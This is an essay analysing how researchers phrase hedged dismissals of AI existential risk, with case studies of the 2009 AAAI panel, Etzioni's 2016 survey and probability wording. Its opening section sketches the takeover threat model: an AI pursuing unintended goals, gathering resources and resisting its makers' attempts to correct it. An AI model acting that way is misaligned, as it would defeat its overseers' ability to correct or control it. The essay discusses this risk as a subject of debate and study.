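# Hedged dismissals of AI risk among researchers: the common phrasings and why they persist

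## What a hedged dismissal is

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People also use the phrase for smaller harms, such as biased software or lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both people who worry about AI risk and their critics treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though each survey of researchers words the definition differently. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in practically every field, including planning and persuasion as well as mathematics.

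The core worry is that a very capable system will pursue goals its makers did not intend. It is hard to state exactly what people want from a machine, and harder to get a stated goal into one. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the case for AI risk step by step before objecting to it, includes the premise that nobody knows a procedure for giving an AI system a specific goal, and that machine learning will generally yield some goal other than the one its trainers had in mind. Whatever the goal turns out to be, a system can pursue it better if it stays switched on, has more resources and keeps anyone from rewriting the goal. So it has reason to resist when its makers notice the mistake and try to correct it. If by then it plans and persuades far better than they do, perhaps after a period of improving its own design, they may fail. (There is also a separate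 route to disaster through misuse, where somebody uses AI to make, say, a biological weapon. That one needs no superintelligence at all.)

Prominent researchers disagree about whether AI poses a risk of human extinction. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, in his letter *Existential Risk?* (2023), wrote that he really respected the signatories but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

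Optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree mostly about how the world works. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI from eight years of a long-running interview podcast. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then paired opposing arguments and identified the premises where each pair first diverged. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of these premises, forecasts 26%, and values only 11%. Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer and well-known optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how gradually capability will arrive and whether people could recover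 from a failure. A sceptic can have reasons for a view on either question, and others can ask to hear them.

### Three parts

A hedged dismissal grants some AI risk and then plays it down so far that nothing need be done differently. Here is an invented one:

> Superintelligent AI could be dangerous in principle, but it is many decades away, so there is no need to worry about it now.

"Could be dangerous in principle" is the concession. "Many decades away" is the minimising claim. A speaker can also minimise the risk by calling it improbable or by pointing to something worse. "No need to worry about it now" is the practical conclusion.

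People leave some of this out in ordinary speech. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their podcast corpus rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers stated 95% of their forecasts but left out more than 40% of their value judgements. If hedged dismissals follow the same pattern, a listener will usually hear "decades away" and have to supply the judgement that dangers decades away can wait. Pessimists leave premises out too, and doing so isn't underhand, but it means listeners often have to reconstruct the practical conclusion before they can assess it.

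In a flat dismissal, by contrast, the speaker concedes nothing. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists many examples, including "nonsense", "technopanic" and "so ludicrous that it defies logic".

A hedged dismissal is harder to distinguish from a reasoned low estimate, which gives a low probability or a late date along with its grounds, its time span and what would change it. For example, a researcher might put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 at one in a thousand because she expects AI's unreliability to keep people in charge of every important decision. She might add that she would raise the figure if companies began handing whole research programmes over to machines. She may be wrong, but she has made a claim that others can check and has not dismissed the risk.

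The wording alone won't always show whether a passage is a hedged dismissal or a reasoned case. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) allows that his observations "do not reduce to zero the existential threat from superintelligence", and in the next sentence warns against letting fear of "very improbable negative outcomes" delay the benefits of AI. Quoted alone, the two sentences look like a hedged dismissal, because they contain a concession, a minimising claim and a practical conclusion. But they close an argument that an unfriendly superintelligence belongs to a class of problems which it is rational to assume we will solve. A reader can examine that class and decide whether the problem belongs in it, so in context the sentences are at least partly a reasoned case.

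### The existing catalogues

Writers who collect sceptical arguments usually sort them by subject or by the error they supposedly contain. Yampolskiy grouped 35 objections under six headings. The largest group is technical, with 13 objections such as "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "We can Always just Turn it Off". The five objections about priorities include "Too Far" and "Something Else is More Important", both of which appear in many hedged dismissals. The other four headings cover the feasibility of safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous objections.

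He also separates the sceptic, who doubts the danger from future superintelligence, from the denier, who rejects any concern at all, even about systems already in use. Denial, he adds, is often implicit: people "accept the science but fail to come to terms with it", or never act on what they accept. This is close to a hedged dismissal, except that the hedged dismisser offers the minimising claim as a reason for doing nothing, while someone who accepts a danger and does nothing may offer no reason.

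Yampolskiy borrows another classification from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says technical audiences respond to the subject with "But, but, but...". Some deny that the problem is real. Others deflect by accepting that it is real but arguing that nobody should try to solve it, perhaps because other things matter more. Others propose an instant fix. Hedged dismissals are mostly deflections in Russell's sense, though they come close to denial when they claim that superintelligence is very unlikely ever to arrive.

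A later and much longer survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts the arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". It has ten headings, including "Crux of Time Illusion" for the view that the danger is too far off. Calling a view an illusion presumes that it is wrong before the argument for it has been considered. The survey is more generous in its definitions, describing a sceptic as someone who recognises the potential for harm, doubts its extent and wants more research, and a denialist as someone who dismisses the danger. A hedged dismissal fits neither definition, since it combines the sceptic's concession with the denialist's lack of interest in doing anything.

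Both catalogues are valuable as inventories of what people say but weaker as assessments. Yampolskiy dismisses most objections in a few sentences and thinks it difficult for a sharp mind to read the best literature and remain unconvinced. He discloses that, as a safety researcher, he would benefit from the growth of his field. An index by subject also can't separate a good version of an objection from a bad one. "Too Far", for example, covers both researchers who have worked out a forecast and those who have none.

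### Four tests

Telling those two apart requires asking how a speaker supports the minimising claim and what the speaker concludes from it, and four questions are usually enough to do this.

1. Does the speaker give a number or a date? "Unlikely" and "not soon" stretch to fit almost anything that happens.
2. Does the speaker give grounds, and do they bear on the claim?
3. Does the speaker say what would change their mind?
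4. Does the practical conclusion follow from the minimising claim? A danger can be distant and still take a long time to prepare for.

In one published example, the computer scientists Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) judged the probability of the singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, to be "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and added that most leading AI researchers agreed. They put no number on the probability and no date on "the foreseeable future". They say that a meaningful probability is difficult to compute.

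Dubhashi and Lappin do give grounds, in reply to futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil and others had argued that superintelligence was inevitable because of Moore's Law, the long exponential growth in the power of computer chips. Dubhashi and Lappin reply that the law concerns hardware speed, that it will run into physical limits, and that the analogy between chips and intelligence is misplaced. This is a respectable answer to Kurzweil, but it gives less support to "exceedingly small", because the probability also depends on the other arguments for superintelligence.

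The statement doesn't answer the third question, because it names no result that would raise the estimate. On the fourth, even if the singularity is very improbable, anyone who concluded that AI risk needs no attention would still have to address misuse and weigh a probability of unknown size against the cost of precautions. The statement is therefore better than a shrug but falls short of a reasoned low estimate.

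A statement can fail these tests and still be true. People are often right about things they could not put a number on, and an interview leaves little room for time spans and conditions. The tests also apply to statements by people who are worried about AI. The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics, opened a discussion of AI risk with Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. As quoted there, the estimate includes a number and a time span but no grounds.

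### Five experts, three noes

*Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) collects answers to its title question from five researchers at Australian institutions, each a few short paragraphs long. Three said no. An editor chose the five, so their answers can't show what researchers in general think, but the differences between them make the discussion a good first exercise.

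The clearest hedged dismissal comes from Simon Coghlan, a digital ethicist at the University of Melbourne. He minimises the risk by saying there is little evidence of a devastating superintelligence "coming any time soon". He later concedes that nobody can rule out a breakthrough that overcomes the limits of present systems, though he adds that nobody can assume one. He concludes that overemphasising speculative threats risks distracting people from climate change and from present harms such as biased automated decisions. He gives no date, but he does argue that large language models lack a reliable capacity for logical, factual and conceptual understanding, which implies what would change his mind. That argument is about the systems of October 2025, and later ones may not have the same limits.

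His conclusion is the weak point. Overemphasising anything is a mistake by definition, so warning against it doesn't establish how much emphasis would be right. He also assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues examined that assumption at length and found little support for it.

Aaron Snoswell, who works on AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, gives a similar answer and adds a second argument. He plays down the risk by calling current systems "stochastic parrots", a common jibe at programs that string words together by statistical pattern without understanding them, and by saying that the whole approach is inherently limited. He concedes that future paradigms could change this assessment and that such advances are notoriously hard to predict. He concludes that people should work on oversight and responsible development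 "rather than speculating about a hypothetical superintelligence". Like Coghlan, he gives reasons but no date, and he says in general terms what would change his mind. But if the advances are that hard to predict, one can't be confident of seeing them in time, which weakens his conclusion. He does recommend action, though, and good oversight might also reduce the risk from superintelligence, depending on what the overseers look for.

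Snoswell's second argument is that all AI risks ultimately stem from human choices. Sarah Vivienne Bentley, a research scientist at Australia's national science agency, relies almost entirely on this argument. She allows that "perhaps AI does pose an existential threat", in the sense that it is transforming life as earlier technologies did. But because humans write the code, fund the development and govern the regulation, she concludes that any threat is "human, not machine".

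This is a borderline case of a hedged dismissal, because Bentley doesn't call the danger small or distant. She attributes it to people rather than to AI. People also build, fund and govern nuclear weapons, but nobody takes that as a measure of how dangerous the weapons are. Swoboda and colleagues analyse a similar argument under the name "Argument from Human Frailty" and find that it faces a dilemma. If every bad decision about AI counts as human frailty, then it is trivially true that the risk comes from people, and saying so gives no guidance. If only certain decisions count, somebody has to work out which ones could end in catastrophe, which requires studying the catastrophes.

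Seyedali Mirjalili, a professor of AI at Torrens University Australia and one of the two who answered yes, is more concerned that people will use AI to destroy civilisation than that AI will take over by itself. He agrees with Snoswell and Bentley about where the danger comes from, but he still calls it an existential risk. He sees militarisation as the clearest path and wants limits on how armed forces use AI. Part of the three-to-two split is therefore a disagreement about what it means for AI to "pose" a risk.

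Niusha Shafiabady, of the Australian Catholic University, was the other one to answer yes, and the only one of the five to give a number. Citing surveys of machine-learning researchers, she gives a median probability of about 5% for extinction-level outcomes this century and calls it "a small percentage, but not negligible". That sentence could have opened a hedged dismissal, but it ends by stressing the risk, and she goes on to ask for enforceable red lines and testing before release.

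Two of the answers are hedged dismissals, one is borderline, and two clearly aren't hedged dismissals. None of the three "no" answers is a flat dismissal.

The wording of a hedged dismissal does not show why its author chose it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise in their introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later admit that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has a hidden agenda, which is the sounder position. Snoswell disclosed that he had belonged to a team that won research funding from OpenAI for a project that has since ended. Coghlan disclosed no such tie but gave much the same answer, so even if the grant explained Snoswell's answer, Coghlan's would need a different explanation.

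## How the wording works

A hedged dismissal affects the people who hear it, whatever its author's reasons. Linguists and psychologists have studied its components for decades, mostly one at a time and with examples unrelated to AI, such as migraine cures, oil prices and spoilt New Zealanders. Nearly all of these components appear together in a 2009 paragraph by two AI researchers that summarises the views of a panel of their colleagues on the long-term dangers of AI.

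### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, at the meeting in Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009) published an interim summary, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that August.

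One subgroup dealt with fears about where AI might lead. The account of its work begins by saying that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tend "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes" and overlook nearer problems. The chairs grouped hopes of utopia with fears of catastrophe as "radical" views, and reported that the panel was "overall skeptical" of them. The chairs concede nothing at this point, although "overall" leaves room for dissent, and there was some. Scott Alexander notes in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that David McAllester chaired the panel's work on long-term control. McAllester reportedly said that the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. A newspaper quoted him calling it an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

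The chairs then extended the "overall skepticism" to an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, to a "coming singularity", and to "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Someone could easily doubt the first two and still worry about the third, since people can lose control of a system that never improves itself. The chairs did not give separate reasons for each.

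The next sentence begins with "Nevertheless" and reports "a shared sense" that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable "to minimize unexpected outcomes". This is a real concession, but the stated purpose is much more modest than the fear being addressed, since any software bug is an unexpected outcome.

The chairs also conceded more on behalf of a smaller group, "some panelists", who wanted work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible kinds. The chairs added that this work would probably improve understanding of how likely these things are and what risks they carry. The panel had therefore not yet defined what it was sceptical about, or established how improbable it was.

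In the last sentence, the group retracts much of this. It suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". It also wanted attention to return to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The group could consistently think the radical outcomes improbable and want research to firm up that estimate, but it is harder to see why the public should hear the estimate before the research was done, without being told that the research was still needed.

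The paragraph doesn't include a rationale. The closest thing to one is at the end of the document, where Horvitz and Selman explain why their panel differed from the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. The biologists of 1975 had just gained the ability to modify genetic material, were moving fast, and met during a moratorium on their own research. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. The panel's comfort therefore seems to have rested partly on how slowly AI was progressing. The chairs did not quantify "low likelihood", give any dates, or say what would make the panel less comfortable.

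Elsewhere the panel was more willing to act early. A second subgroup considered the risk that criminals and hostile governments might put AI into malware. The chairs knew of no case, but they thought it "not difficult to imagine", and the panel favoured research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Perhaps its members could picture step by step how malware would exploit machine learning, but not how a machine would escape control. That would be a fair reason to treat the two dangers differently, but the chairs didn't offer it.

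The panel's position is not a hedged dismissal as section 1 defined it, because the panel asked for research. It becomes one when somebody quotes only the last sentence. Selective reporting can also easily make a statement like this sound more alarmed than it is. For example, the press coverage that AAAI lists includes a July 2009 *New York Times* story headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

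### Five years later

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014, Selman recalled a general sentiment on the panel that AI needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". The panelists had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This is milder than the public message of 2009. "No high urgency" is a claim about timing, so a person who thinks the eventual danger quite probable can accept it, but they can't accept "low likelihood".

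Selman then reported a change of sentiment "among a good fraction of AI researchers". He attributed this mainly to machine perception, which had started to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had built planning and reasoning techniques assuming that something else would supply the perceptual input, but nothing did. He described Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, as having driven around "blind". Once machines began to see and hear, the older techniques had the input they needed. Neural networks made this possible by combining core ideas from the mid-1980s with several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Large companies were also investing on a scale new to the field.

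In one respect this is to the researchers' credit. They had been comfortable partly because progress was slow, progress sped up, and many of them changed their minds, as people with a reasoned low estimate ought to. But Selman also remarked that nobody had predicted the advance, and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks before it came. The "low likelihood" of 2009 was a forecast from a field that did not foresee its own next five years. (His account is an insider's impression, and "a good fraction" is not a count.)

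The change of mood did not bring agreement about what to do. Selman thought AI researchers might unite behind a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but he thought restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder. He saw more promise in safeguards, either provable constraints on how a system behaves or separate AI modules that monitor it while it runs. Similar research had appeared in 2009 as a concession introduced by "nevertheless", and it was now the main proposal.

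### Concessions and disclaimers

Conceding a point normally weakens a speaker's position, but *Show concessions* (Antaki and Wetherell, 1999) describes a way of conceding that strengthens it. The speaker makes a claim, concedes something, and then repeats the claim. *Show concession* (Antaki, 2023) gives the example of a speaker who says that New Zealanders aren't spoilt in the way Americans are, allows that there are always "extremes", and concludes that the average New Zealander is basically unspoilt. The speaker has raised the obvious objection in a weak form and dismissed it before anyone else could raise a stronger one.

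The panel's paragraph follows the same outline, from scepticism through "nevertheless" to low likelihood, but only the panel concedes anything. One way to test whether a concession matters is to delete it and see whether the advice changes. Without "could be dangerous in principle", the advice in the invented example in section 1 is still that there is no need to worry now. But deleting the panel's "nevertheless" sentence would also remove the call for research on verification.

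Antaki and Wetherell also found speakers using the pattern to attack. In what they call a Trojan horse, the speaker puts a caricature of the other side into the concession. "Of course a robot army might rise up one day, but..." would be an example, since it appears to concede a point to people worried about AI, but few of them argue that point. The worry set out in section 1 doesn't depend on robots or malice. Other speakers use "cheapeners", which devalue the opposing case even while endorsing it, or add a sting in the tail that overturns what they have just conceded. The research is a close analysis of how people talk, so it shows how the device works but doesn't measure how many listeners it persuades.

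A concession can also protect the speaker. Hewitt and Stokes (1975), in *Disclaimers*, studied how people prepare listeners for a remark that might cause trouble, and they counted hedges as one type of disclaimer. Weatherall (2023), in *Disclaimer*, reports two of their examples, "I'm not prejudiced but" and "I know this sounds stupid". The speaker uses such a phrase to prevent a conclusion that listeners might draw about him. In the same way, a researcher who says "Nobody can rule it out" before dismissing AI risk comes across as open-minded and careful with evidence, whether or not he gives the risk any further thought.

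Researchers who take the prospect seriously use disclaimers too. Alexander quotes Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, who wrote that he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006. Davison introduced this as "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles", and said he hoped he belonged to those circles. Unlike the sceptic, who expects to seem closed-minded, he expected colleagues to think him gullible.

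### The direction of probability words

Most hedged dismissals contain a vague word such as "unlikely" or "possible". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of the research, cites a study in which readers took "not certain" to mean anything from 5% to 70%. It also cites an author who lists "it cannot be ruled out", a standard concession in talk about AI risk, among phrases too indeterminate to be useful.

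Yet the same words clearly point a listener towards an event's happening or not happening, a property Teigen calls directionality. "Possible", "likely" and "a chance" point towards its happening, while "doubtful", "uncertain" and "unlikely" point towards its not happening. A phrase's direction can be found by having people finish a sentence that contains it, a procedure that Teigen (2025), in a lecture, dated to 1995 and called an "acid test". For example, people say that a tennis player has *a chance* of winning a match because she is a strong player, but that it is *uncertain* that she will win because her opponent is good. People typically give reasons on one side only, and almost everyone agrees which side fits a given phrase.

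Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that wording alone can change people's advice, even when their estimate of the probability is much the same. Participants advised a woman who was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" of it helping said they would recommend it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. Yet people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. In a third group, which was given only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

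The size of the effect may not carry over to AI risk, because Marianne was hoping for a cure and AI risk concerns an outcome that nobody wants. But the effect isn't confined to medicine or good news. Teigen describes a study of flood forecasts in which the direction of the wording predicted how correct people judged a forecast, and how surprised they were, better than how high the probability was.

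The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people most often used "unlikely" and "improbable" for outcomes that never occur. Asked for an improbable exam grade, for instance, they chose one that no student had received over one that a few had. A researcher who means one chance in ten may therefore leave an audience thinking of zero. Adding a number helps, but mainly if it comes first. "Unlikely (20% chance)" still pulled people towards the extreme, while "20% chance (unlikely)" left their answers spread fairly evenly around the right one. *Verbal probabilities*, a 2019 study, also found that readers' interpretations varied more for negative terms like "unlikely" than for positive terms like "likely".

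The direction of a phrase even affects who gets credit afterwards. In an early study that Teigen recalled in his lecture, one forecaster says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20, and another says it is "not quite certain". Two thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when a separate group imagined that the price did reach $20, two thirds judged the first forecaster more right. His wording had pointed toward the event, even though it suggested a lower probability. Someone who calls an AI catastrophe "possible in principle but very unlikely" has pointed both ways, and can later quote whichever half fits the outcome.

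Researchers can use these phrases in good faith, because speakers choose between positive and negative phrases partly in response to what others have said. Teigen reports that people use negative phrases to correct an estimate they think is too high and positive ones to correct an estimate they think is too low. They call a 60% chance "probable" if it has risen from 30%, and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90%. The 2009 panel was answering futurists and films. Horvitz and Selman mention growing concern among the general population and a forthcoming film called "The Singularity is Near". A researcher with the same probability in mind who was trying to rouse complacent colleagues would have chosen positive phrases.

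### One chance in twenty, described twice

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%. She could report her view in either of these sentences:

> An AI catastrophe this century is unlikely.

> An AI catastrophe this century is a real possibility.

Both are fair descriptions of 5%. With "because" added, the first continues naturally with reasons for calm, such as that present systems are unreliable and that engineers will notice and fix problems. The second continues with reasons for alarm, such as that nobody knows how to give an AI system a specific goal. The researcher may believe all of these, and may have reached 5% by weighing them against each other, but each sentence brings to mind only half of them. With "so" added, the first leads to "so there is no need to change course" and the second to "so somebody should be working on it".

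Official vocabularies don't settle which sentence is right. Among the scales Teigen compares, 5% is "very unlikely" on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's and "highly unlikely" on NATO's. But one health authority has recommended calling any medical risk above 1% "high", while students and doctors, asked what "low risk" means, gave figures of about 5–10%. A 5% risk can therefore be called very unlikely, high or low, depending on who describes it. Whether it is acceptable depends on the stakes and the cost of precautions, which none of these adjectives conveys.

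A bare number is more neutral than a word, but not completely neutral. Teigen reports that when people had to complete a sentence about "an X% chance", they gave reasons for expecting the event about half the time even when X was only 30. For unwelcome events, most people gave such reasons at still lower figures. A sceptic could reasonably complain that "a 5% chance of extinction" sounds more alarming than the speaker's judgement warrants. Niusha Shafiabady's answer in section 1 avoided this problem by giving both the number and her judgement of it.

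### What the two sides recommended

If people can word the same estimate this differently, some of the quarrel over AI risk may have been about wording. Alexander argued something like this in 2015. In his summary, sceptics and believers agreed that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, and that a few bright people should probably start work on the early parts of the problem. They differed only in which point they emphasised by putting it last. The sceptics began with "although" and the point about starting work, then ended on not panicking, while the believers reversed the order.

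His evidence included two well-known sceptics. Yann LeCun had described questions about the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Asked to clarify, he said that even if the risk was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions, though there was "quite a bit of time". Horvitz, the co-chair of the 2009 panel, told the American radio network NPR that the stakes were so high that even if there was only "a low, small chance", it was worth "time and effort to be proactive". In both statements the minimising claim follows "even if", and the speaker then recommends action, which makes them nearly the reverse of hedged dismissals. One headline about Horvitz nonetheless read "Nothing To Fear From Artificial Intelligence".

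The two sides, then, differed mostly in tone about the immediate next step, which was to pay a few researchers. That costs so little that a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and a person who puts it at one in three can both support it, so their shared support is almost no evidence that they agree on the risk. Alexander himself identified a disagreement of substance. Some people thought humanity could deal with the problem when it arrived, while others feared a "hard takeoff", in which events move too fast for anyone to prepare once they have begun. A few researchers might be enough for years if LeCun was right about the time available, but if takeoff is fast, they are only the start of work that has to be finished before it begins, so the two camps would disagree over the first expensive proposal.

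Alexander was also on the worried side, and he was rebutting articles which claimed that real AI researchers weren't worried. He wrote the believers' sentence himself, and an early commenter on his post wanted more than a few smart people working on the problem. So the two camps probably agreed less than his two sentences suggest.

Tone alone could have mattered. Marianne's advisers had the same probability in mind and gave her opposite advice. Similarly, a funder or student who heard that AI catastrophe was "unlikely" might have drawn a different conclusion from one who heard that it was "a real possibility", even if the experts all had the same probability in mind.

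### Is hedging simply honest?

One objection to treating hedges with suspicion is that "possible but unlikely" may be the most accurate thing a researcher can say. Nobody knows whether superintelligence will arrive or what it would do, and scientists are supposed to acknowledge what they don't know.

Linguistic evidence strongly supports this objection. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, found that hedges made up more than one word in fifty in 26 research articles in cell and molecular biology. Across 56 articles from eight disciplines, hedges averaged 14.6 per thousand words, ranging from 8.2 in electrical engineering to 20.0 in marketing, with physics at 9.6 and philosophy at 18.5. They were almost three times as common in research articles as in textbooks from the same fields, because textbooks mostly present claims that everyone already accepts. Forecasts about superintelligence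 are far from textbook knowledge, so they should contain many hedges. It may also be right to withhold a number. Teigen cites a "congruence principle" that the precision of an estimate should match how uncertain the matter is, and a forecast of a 3.7% chance of extinction would be too precise by that standard.

According to Hyland, hedges make claims more precise, protect the writer's reputation in case a claim fails, and show respect for readers, who may disagree. One way to protect a reputation is to use impersonal phrases such as "it seems that", which blur who holds the view. The 2009 summary has several of these, including "there was overall skepticism" and "there was a shared sense", neither of which identifies who held the view. Impersonal phrasing can also increase trust. Teigen reports a study in which people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said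 "I am very uncertain". Hyland warns that it is often impossible to find a single motive behind a hedge, so the same phrase may be both candid and self-protective.

In *Hedging as a Fallacy of Language*, Jason (1988) argued that hedging is common enough to join the recognised fallacies. A biologist who writes "may cause" because she has not yet shown causation commits no fallacy, but the charge is more plausible against someone who hedges only half of a statement.

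Researchers who dismiss AI risk in this way typically say that danger "could" arise "in principle" but that there is no need to worry, which hedges only the first claim. But if nobody knows that superintelligence will be dangerous, nobody knows that it will be harmless or far off either. Honesty about uncertainty therefore explains why they concede that danger is possible, but not why they conclude that there is no need to worry. A consistent hedger would say that there is *probably* no need to worry *yet*, and a listener could then ask how probable that is and how long it will stay true.

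Teigen points out that a speaker can give a range and stay credible, so honesty doesn't require choosing between a vague word and a spuriously exact number. Teigen also suggests that communicators who want to be balanced alternate between complementary frames. Our researcher with her 5% might say, "I think it's somewhere between one and ten per cent, which makes it unlikely and also a real possibility."

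## "Not any time soon": dismissal by date

Many hedged dismissals play down the risk by calling it distant rather than unlikely. The forecast "superintelligence is decades away" supports "no need to worry now" only if preparation can wait. Some distant problems, such as the death of the sun, need no planning this year, but a thirty-year-old already has good reason to start saving for retirement.

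"Not any time soon" is also unusually hard to refute. A researcher who says "not before 2040" has to defend or revise the claim as 2040 approaches, but "soon" is counted from the day of speaking, so a researcher can repeat "not any time soon" every year without contradicting himself. Only the arrival of superintelligence would prove him wrong, and by then it would be too late to prepare.

Andrew Ng's comparison with Mars is probably the best-known example. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, says he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported him using the line again at a San Francisco conference that March, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quoted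 it a year later. Ng gave Splinter a rough date for evil AI, hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, but added "I don't know". When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng said human-level AI would need very different algorithms, and the interviewer remarked that this didn't answer the question.

Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars assumes both points in dispute: that there will be a long warning and that waiting is harmless. Overpopulation develops slowly, so colonists would have decades of census data before crowding hurt them, and it can't begin until people settle there. Ng was also answering a fear of machines that become conscious or evil, and the worry set out in section 1 requires neither.

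### Etzioni's one question

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had survey data on when researchers expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI, the association behind the 2009 panel, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, whom it had honoured for a decade or more of significant work in the field. Its only question quoted the definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought AI risk to a wide public, and asked when "we will achieve" it.

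Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose "in the next 10 years". Six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, with the headline that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years off as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He combined the last two groups and so could say, as BioEdge reported at the time, that 92% of the respondents placed superintelligence beyond that horizon.

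The survey is decent evidence that few senior AI scientists in 2016 expected superintelligence by 2041, but it can't support much more than that. The "more than 25 years" option had no upper limit, so a Fellow thinking of 2042 and a Fellow thinking of the year 3000 would both have chosen it. The question also asked for a single date, so someone who saw a one-in-five chance of superintelligence by 2030 but thought 2060 more likely would have given the same answer as someone who saw no chance before 2060.

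The horizon also moves as time passes. When Etzioni asked in 2016, it fell in 2041, which is now only 15 years away. A Fellow who had 2045 in mind then, and still does, would have placed it beyond the foreseeable horizon in 2016 but would tick the 10-to-25-year box today, even if she had learned nothing new.

### The rebuttal

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine within six weeks, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main complaint was that Etzioni had asked only about timing but drawn a conclusion about danger. They pointed out that Bostrom had asked researchers about harm, and that more than half of those who answered saw a substantial chance of a bad outcome.

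Russell had himself answered Etzioni's survey and ticked "more than 25 years". Bostrom had written that researchers' median forecasts gave too little weight to late arrival. By Etzioni's reasoning, two of the people best known for worrying about superintelligence did not think it a threat. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should ignore catastrophic risks just because most experts put them more than 25 years away, and observed that the same logic would justify ignoring climate change. They added that the same data could have carried the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline would have been just as loose, since a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable, but it shows how differently an editor could have presented the same results.

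They also make a weaker argument from the history of physics. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about the prospects of his own field, but anyone can answer it with a technology that enthusiasts promised and never delivered. If experts are poor at predicting dates, that counts against confident early forecasts as well as confident late ones.

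Etzioni replied briefly and graciously on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said all three of them agreed that scientists should judge the risk from data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote of their remaining differences that "time will tell". He did not defend the inference his critics had attacked, from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

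### "Imminent"

Etzioni also belonged to the 17-member panel behind a more official reassurance, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks et al., 2016), published in September 2016. It was the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Eric Horvitz had set up as a successor to the 2009 panel. In his slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) quotes the report's central finding on AI risk: "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The next sentence gives as a reason that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to "in the near future".

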